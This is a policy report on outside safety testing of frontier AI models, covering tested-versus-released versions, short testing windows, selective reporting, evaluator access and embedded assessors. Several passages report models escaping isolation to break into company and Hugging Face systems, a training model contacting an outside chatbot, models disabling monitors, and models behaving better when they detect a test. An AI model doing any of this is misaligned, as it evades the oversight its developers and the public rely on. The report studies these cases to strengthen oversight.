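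The gap between what evaluators test and what a company has is largest when the company keeps a stronger model for its own staff. Evaluators don't test that model, just as weapons inspectors don't search an undeclared cellar. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models "intended to be public or production-ready", though it says it provides deeper access when an evaluation needs it.

### Meta's entry on LMArena

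In April 2025, Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick. A version of it was already competing on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena uses the votes to score and rank the models. Users then noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

Chatbot Arena ranks models on performance, not safety, so the episode is no evidence about how Meta handles safety tests. But LMArena then added the released model to the same leaderboard, so outsiders could see how much the choice of version mattered. The customised entry had done well, but according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the released model came 32nd.

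Meta said that it had tuned its entry for conversation and that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The entry's full name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", also suggested that it was not the standard product. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said it would change its policies.

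Someone who knew only the leaderboard score would have expected the downloadable model to do much better than it did. It is harder to tell whether Meta meant to mislead anyone, because a company could have submitted the same entry either to win the ranking or to get early feedback on a chattier model.

### Picking the best of 27

Meta also tested 27 private variants on LMArena's main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on its leaderboard for image tasks, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Developers could test variants without releasing them all or publishing every score. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer can therefore raise its ranking by testing many variants and releasing the one that scores highest.

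This can work even if the variants are equally good, because each score partly depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that one variant scores less than z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function, so the chance that all 27 do is

Φ(z)^27

The top score has an even chance of being at least about 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected value is slightly higher, at about 2.0. The expected gain is about 1.5 standard deviations with ten variants and about 0.6 with two.

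Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck by secretly entering the same model twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. On this kind of scale, a model with a 20-point lead over another would win only about 53 percent of the votes between them, but 20 extra points can move a model up several places when many scores are close.

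The same researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both finalists for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though the margins of error overlap slightly. The effect of testing many variants is less clear because the paper gives two inconsistent simulation results. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, and another at about 50 points from 20. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

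LMArena disputes that entering several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage. According to the news site The Decoder, it replied that the rankings include only the model a developer finally releases, and that it tries to meet every developer's testing requests within its capacity. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena adds that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It also promises that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes after release.

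This deals well with luck, since new voters have no reason to share the earlier voters' accidental preferences. But variants usually also differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and the best is expected to score about 28 points above the mean. About half of that lead is luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 14 points will remain, because Arena voters really do prefer that variant.

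That remaining lead is fair in a contest about what Arena voters like, but it is less useful to a buyer who wants to know how well the developer builds models for other work. Willison similarly argues that the unpublished scores of the dropped variants would have helped people judge the developers. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it.

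In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would usually prefer a low score. If a model's true score is one standard deviation of measurement error above the level that would trigger extra precautions, a single test would wrongly place it below that level about 16 percent of the time. If the developer tested three equally capable checkpoints and reported only the lowest score, the chance would rise to about 40 percent, and with 27 checkpoints to about 99 percent. These figures assume that errors on different checkpoints are independent, which exaggerates the effect if evaluators use the same questions each time. Still, readers of a safety report need to know how many versions the developer tested before choosing which result to publish.

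### How long evaluators have had

An evaluator who receives the right version may still have too little time to test it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects statements about access from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some details may be wrong. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the others, and SecureBio is an organisation that tests for biological risks.

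| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before release |
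| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week with an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days with two pre-release checkpoints |

These periods are not strictly comparable, because some cover the days an evaluator had access and others only the days it spent testing. Many developers publish no figure, so the table may not represent the industry.

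The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether METR had access throughout. The other periods in the table are all shorter than 20 business days.

A few extra weeks of testing can greatly raise the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and evaluators have a 10 percent chance of finding it on each working day. They would have about a 27 percent chance of finding it within 3 days and about 88 percent within 20. Real evaluators probably find less at the start, because they first have to connect their software and learn how the model behaves.

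A careful evaluator with little time may reach no conclusion. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Someone who heard only that Apollo had tested the model before release might have assumed that Apollo had found no problems.

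### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Some described less thorough tests and a lack of resources.

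These sources were probably right that testing periods got shorter, though not every tester had only days. METR says it worked on o3 and o4-mini for three weeks. The longer period for GPT-4 is less certain, because miclchen found that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 but found no statement of how long each expert had access.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints and then developed them further. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automated testing had made the work more efficient and the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

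Two checkpoints can perform almost equally well on short tasks and still differ on long ones. A model that completes each step correctly 85 percent of the time will finish a ten-step task about 20 percent of the time. If further training raises its reliability to 93 percent per step, it will finish about 48 percent of the time. OpenAI may have been right that its last changes were harmless, but the best way to confirm this would be to repeat some of the longest tests on the released model.

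OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as training a model on biological data to see how much it could then help with a weapon. The Financial Times also reported that the company had done this only with older and less capable models. Heidecke's point about automation doesn't answer that criticism, because faster tests of the ordinary model would not show what the specially trained version could do.

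### Risks before public release

Even a thorough test of the final version can come too late if the model is already dangerous while only the company has it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, contrasts AI with cars and children's toys. Testing those products before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is still keeping it secret.

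METR describes several ways this could happen. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an AI agent working for the company could pursue a goal nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. The agent could do this even during training. A developer can end outsiders' use of a public model by withdrawing it, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

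METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary. It also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before many employees start using the model. It calls for better security, monitoring of internal use and more openness about models that the public can't use.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave this argument a good deal of support. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into some of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A test tied to public release would therefore not have covered it.

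In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The July break-in also shows a difficulty with METR's advice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking skills fully. Evaluators often need a model without filters for the same reason. These tests can themselves be dangerous, so developers that test earlier also need to contain the model better.

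Running the usual tests sooner is not enough either. OpenAI let some staff use a model designed to work on problems for long periods, and they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The limited internal use that revealed these failures was itself a risk, but an outside evaluator with the existing tests would probably have missed them too, at any stage.

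### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a new account of its precautions, on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave safely. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Letting staff use a model is a big step, because the model can then access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

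Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of employees' past work with the company's coding assistant, which may make them more realistic than invented tasks. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that public users will face. Before public release, it runs more tests and reviews any warnings from the period of staff use.

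These rules meet much of METR's demand for earlier testing. But according to 日本時事新聞, third parties test only the most capable models, and only before public release. OpenAI decides earlier, based on its own review, whether employees can use a model. An internal advisory group may check such decisions, and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, supervises them.

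The committee seems willing to slow the company down. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. That is some evidence of real oversight, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to tell them which models exist and how the reviews went. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published their own investigations of the July break-in, but only after the damage had occurred.

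OpenAI's staged reviews, like the IAEA's Additional Protocol, move checks to earlier stages, but so far the company does most of the checking itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

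### Ordinary reasons for the gaps

A developer with nothing to hide will often give evaluators an earlier version, because training continues during testing. If testing takes four weeks and starts only after training ends, the release is delayed by at least four weeks. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Anthropic acknowledged giving evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". A crowded release schedule would explain this at least as well as an attempt to conceal something.

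Developers also typically end up with several candidate models, each better at different tasks, and have to compromise, as Singh and colleagues note. When outside testing starts, a developer may not know which one it will sell. OpenAI gave testers several versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, at different stages of training and with safeguards of varying completeness, and released the model in May. Testers could see how the model was changing, though it would have been harder to tell which of their findings still applied to the final version.

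Companies have sound reasons to limit access to some versions. A model without filters is dangerous if it leaks, and arranging the security it requires takes time. Running thousands of agents for an evaluator would be expensive, and a company may reasonably keep an experimental model private because it expects to abandon it.

A difference between the tested and released models is desirable when it results from the developer training away a fault that evaluators found. The developer must then decide whether to send the repaired model back for testing. Another full test would delay the release again, but without one, nobody outside the company would know whether the repair worked or caused a new fault. Evaluators could save time by repeating a random selection of the original tests, but they would need to be sure they had the version the company was about to release.

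## What AI testers may examine and publish

An evaluator who may only send prompts to a model learns how it answers. With access to the training data and the company's monitoring logs, the evaluator can also learn why the model answers that way and what it has already done inside the company. The developer usually decides how much access to give and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

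### What each access level includes

Charnock and colleagues pair each depth of access to the model, from black-box (prompts and replies only) to white-box (the whole system), with an amount of information from the developer. Even at the lowest level, the developer may give evaluators much more than ordinary chat access by showing them the model's unedited reasoning, switching off the filters, or lending them a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer shares little other information at this level. For example, it might say only whether any of its own test results conflicted with the evaluators' results.

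At the middle level, called grey-box, evaluators can also train the model on their own data. The developer explains how it ran its tests, how large the samples were, and what share of the training data covers subjects that have both peaceful and harmful uses. At the highest level, evaluators can alter the model's internal signals, search the training data under controlled conditions, and read full test reports and transcripts.

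Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level of access might be enough for a minor update. They would reserve the highest for a model with a leap in ability, or for a release that depends on the evaluators' results. Real arrangements often mix the levels, since a developer can let evaluators see its records without giving them access to the weights.

### One safety claim at each level

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion while the company's own staff were using them. Subversion means trying to defeat the methods that keep a model under control, for example by disabling a monitor.

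Evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies can still simulate an office, give the model a job there, and include a way for it to turn off its monitor. If the model turns the monitor off, they know that it sometimes attempts subversion. If it leaves the monitor on, they have learned how it behaved in the simulation but have no direct evidence of how it behaves inside OpenAI.

The model's reasoning may show whether it flipped the switch by accident or to avoid notice. A version without safeguards may reveal a tendency that safety training had suppressed. Evaluators with access to the model's internals can look for signs of a deceptive goal that never appears in its replies. But the claim is about the model's past actions, and the weights hold no record of those because using a model does not change its weights.

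For that, evaluators need the company's records. Suppose staff ran a million sessions last month and the model attempted subversion in 20 of them. The formula for sampling canisters of plutonium gives the number of sessions that evaluators must read at random to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one attempt:

n = 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) ≈ 139,000

If they read only 1,000 transcripts, the chance is about 2 percent. People could not read 139,000 in a few weeks. Another AI model could screen them, though it would probably miss some attempts.

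Evaluators can save time by starting with the sessions that the company's monitors flagged. If the monitors flagged 2,000 sessions, including 15 of the 20 attempts, evaluators who read all 2,000 carefully would find those 15. But they would miss any misbehavior in teams that no monitor covered or in sessions missing from the logs. An evaluator with full access to the weights but no logs would therefore know less about this claim than one without access to the weights who could read everything the staff had asked the model to do.

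### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

Some models recognise tests and behave better during them, which can make results less reliable even when the developer is honest. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research group AVERI, argues that evaluators looking for deception therefore need more than prompts and replies. The minimum access it lists includes the model's unedited reasoning, permission to train the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations, the internal signals a model produces while working out an answer. Safety training can stop a model from expressing a goal without removing the goal, and Apollo thinks training is less likely to hide the goal in the activations than in the replies.

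Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This would make it hard for a company to dismiss a method as unnecessary while using it. But outsiders would have to know which methods the company had used, and a company could satisfy the rule by testing less thoroughly itself.

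Apollo specialises in the tests that would benefit from such access, so it has an interest in the outcome. But Charnock and colleagues also conclude that access to the whole system allows the most accurate evaluations. They add that it brings the greatest security risk.

Access to the model would still not show testers how the company operates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

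### What METR took on trust about GPT-5

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much an outside evaluator may have to accept without checking. METR could run GPT-5 on its own tasks and examine the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues record that, for OpenAI's internal findings, METR had an attestation, a formal statement from the company that METR's results did not contradict them.

An attestation is better than silence, because a false one would be a definite lie that an employee could expose. But METR could not confirm the attestation without seeing the internal results. Two sets of results can also be consistent because the tests measured different things. If an evaluator finds that a model cannot finish a week-long software project, and the company finds that a specially trained version can plan a cyberattack, the company could truthfully attest that its results do not contradict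 the evaluator's.

METR also used what it called an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the published report left out some details of this checklist and its specific language. It also left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI six days before the release. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions.

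The exact wording of an assurance matters to anyone who later wants to hold a company to it. A company that had never tested for dangerous behaviour could truthfully say "we found no dangerous behaviour", but not "we tested for dangerous behaviour and found none".

### Who shapes the findings

A developer that chooses its evaluators influences which problems they are likely to find. Specialists in biological weapons might do excellent work and never notice that a model sabotages code. The developer can also limit the questions evaluators may ask. If they may only check the developer's claims, they are in much the same position as inspectors who may only count the canisters on a state's list. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and wants evaluators to investigate their own hypotheses.

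Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and more easily spot an evaluator who had been too friendly to a company. Trade secrets limit how much evaluators can publish. Even METR's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Cotra considers fairly open, did not include the prompts METR used in its analysis.

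METR tried a more independent arrangement in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of the companies could veto the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each could leave silently at any point before approving the release of its own information.

A silent exit creates the same difficulty as silence from Dye's managers, who might be withholding bad news or might have none. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, and three leave after receiving unfavourable private reports. The public then reads about seven companies with good results and cannot tell that three are missing. Nothing suggests that anyone left METR's exercise, but readers had no way to check.

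METR also described how its need for good relations with companies affected its work. It was slow to challenge redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and these decisions may all have been reasonable, but they show how a report can become less critical without anyone ordering a change.

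### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the publication terms that Сизов (2026) quotes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

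These terms are much better for the public than METR's previous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

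A larger METR project shows what readers can lose through redaction even when an evaluator has good access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

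Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That motive is commercial, but it is plausibly also about safety, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to make AI safe.

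The project began two months before the October announcement, so the broader redaction right probably came from an earlier agreement. It is unclear how much difference the narrower categories would have made. Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a study of how fast its models are improving depends heavily on that information.

Even so, readers learned more than Anthropic had published. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.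 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR could not restrain Anthropic because it had too few people, its staff had social ties to AI companies' employees that would disqualify an accountant from an audit, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. Gyges is right about the last point. It weakens Anthropic's comparison with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The social ties are real too, and METR had disclosed them itself. But they did not prevent METR from reporting, seven weeks later,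 that Anthropic had withheld most of the key evidence. Anthropic would also find it hard to end such a public arrangement without people asking why.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. The company announced a pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it voluntarily, but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise.

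The four assessors have different tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will look for subversion. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some.

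The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI. The Apollo column draws on Mowshowitz and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, continuing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
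| Access | Tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
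| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No results about models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether this was justified | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations affected the conclusions |

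OpenAI has more control over the questions than Anthropic appears to have. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides every request for further access. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. The largest run is a sensible choice because a serious problem there would probably matter most, but METR can learn little from it about smaller runs.

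The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most important restriction on Transluce. At least one of the models it will test is for internal use only, and METR has warned that such models can be dangerous before anyone outside the developer has heard of them. The public will not see Transluce's unredacted findings, but they will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

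The rule about staff conversations has a reasonable purpose, since one employee may be mistaken or speak carelessly. But it also means that Apollo must tell OpenAI about any remark it can't confirm before publishing it. Employees who know this may be less frank, much as Syrian weapons engineers had reason to be when officials sat in on their interviews.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A few weeks' delay protects the public if a report describes a way around the filters and the company needs time to repair them. But if the company releases the model in the meantime, its first users won't know about the problem.

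### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators who depend on a developer's money have a reason not to offend that developer. Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR is funded mainly by donations, refuses funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. Transluce takes no payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

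METR also uses large numbers of free tokens from AI companies, which charge for their models by the token. In the Anthropic project, it used them mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are less compromising than a salary, but an evaluator that relies on them for much of its research would still suffer if a company stopped providing them.

Other arrangements involve closer commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars in such work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. It also knows how those customers use AI, which a small nonprofit may not. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire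 turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire might receive another such offer, so its position differs from a charity's.

Money from a government or an industry-wide fund would weaken these ties. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should see and report.

### Good reasons to keep things closed

An honest developer has strong reasons to restrict outsiders' access. Its training methods may have cost billions of dollars, and a competitor could copy some of them from a good description. Even modest technical access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

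Theft of the weights would be worse. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for years, and the developer could not recall it. Each additional organisation with access gives attackers another target. If each of five evaluators had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10 percent.

METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at its expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also says that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. If a less careful evaluator suffered the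 same attacks, a developer could reasonably refuse to give it anything valuable.

Evaluators could learn whether filters work in practice by reading real conversations, but this could expose what users have told chatbots in private about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The company could remove names, though users can sometimes still be identified. If it supplies only totals, the evaluator has to trust the company's count.

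Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, because someone must set up accounts, answer questions, supervise sensitive work and check drafts for secrets. The people best able to do this are often the safety researchers whom the company needs for its own tests. A large developer can appoint a full-time liaison, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but a small one may have to choose between helping evaluators and fixing the problems they found earlier.

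Evaluators need secrecy as well. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests, and the developer obtains 80 of them and trains the model to refuse those. If the model still answers half of other similar requests, the test will record about 10 harmful answers instead of 50. This could happen without dishonest intent, for example if records of an earlier test were included in the training data. Evaluators who run private tests on a developer's own machines, as Transluce's staff may do at OpenAI, therefore risk exposing those tests to the developer.

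Testers and developers could in principle both keep their secrets by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs the tests on the model and releases only agreed results. Russia and the United States tried a similar approach with devices for checking secret weapon components. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. Until then, the practical compromise is often for testers to work on the developer's premises under strict rules.

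### What restrictions suggest about intent

A request for a restriction is evidence of a hidden aim only if developers with hidden aims are more likely to make it than honest ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers have hidden aims, and that all 50 ask for the right to redact trade secrets, as do 90 percent of the honest developers. Of the 905 that ask, about 5.5 percent have hidden aims, compared with 5 percent of all developers, so the request is very weak evidence.

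A request to ban testers from revealing that anything is missing would be stronger evidence of hiding, because ordinary redactions would already protect most legitimate secrets. If 60 percent of the hiders and 10 percent of the honest developers asked for such a ban, 30 of the 125 developers asking, or 24 percent, would be hiders. Most would still be honest, perhaps asking because their lawyers are cautious, but the observer would have good reason to look more closely.

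By this standard, the known terms at Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence of either company's intentions. Both companies restrict what evaluators may publish for reasons an honest company could easily have, and both let evaluators disclose when the restrictions affected their conclusions. The broader access Anthropic gives does not prove that it is more honest, since it may have fewer secrets it fears losing, or more confidence in METR's security.

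If Transluce finds a serious fault in a model that only OpenAI uses, the public will not learn of it from Transluce's report, whether OpenAI restricted publication to protect a trade secret or to hide the fault.

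## Terms of AI testing that a dishonest developer would find costly

A developer can easily keep a model away from evaluators if nobody outside the company knows it exists. Arms control suggests several testing terms that would make this harder, but some inspection methods work less well on an AI company than on a state, and others work better.

### How a company differs from a state

A bomb programme needs particular materials that only certain plants can make, but a computation can run on any suitable chip, and the chip looks the same afterwards whatever it computed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that satellites and spies alone can't verify rules on AI. A satellite picture shows the size of a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also copy,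 alter or delete a model in less time than it takes to arrange a visit.

In other respects a company is easier to inspect than a government. Its staff can resign, talk to a regulator or join a competitor, which Iraq's weapons scientists could hardly do. Many developers rent computers from cloud providers, whose bills are an independent record of how much computing the developers used. Investors can sue over false statements, and a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, whereas a government that hides weapons usually controls its own courts and police.

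These checks have gaps. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bills to inspect, and employees who hold shares may lose money by reporting a problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also cites reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. Still, a company depends on many people it doesn't control, and good testing terms let evaluators learn what those people know.

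### A register checked against computing records

A register would list every model the developer has trained or is training, including research models used only by staff, previews for partners and versions customised for clients. Without one, auditors could approve the main product and miss a riskier model elsewhere, a danger described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Harack and colleagues suggest recording who created each model, how it performed in tests, and how much computing went into it and any earlier models used to build it.

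The register lists only what the developer declares, so a dishonest developer can leave a model out. Computing records help evaluators check for omissions because a company has a finite number of chips, and chip time used for declared models was not available for undeclared ones.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. The listed training runs, experiments, customer service and idle time account for 41 million, leaving 2.2 million unexplained, the equivalent of about 1,000 chips running the whole time. If the smallest training run that worries evaluators needs 5 million chip-hours, the gap is too small to contain one, but if it needs 1 million, the gap could contain two.

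As with South Africa's uranium, a small percentage error in a large total can be big enough to matter. The method also works much better for large training runs than for small ones. Adapting an existing model can take a tiny fraction of the computing that produced it, so the totals may still match even if an adapted copy is missing from the register. The method also requires evaluators to know about all the chips.

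Baker and colleagues divide the problem for states in a similar way. Inspectors must check what a state declares about its AI computing, then check that it has no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and conclude that states could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

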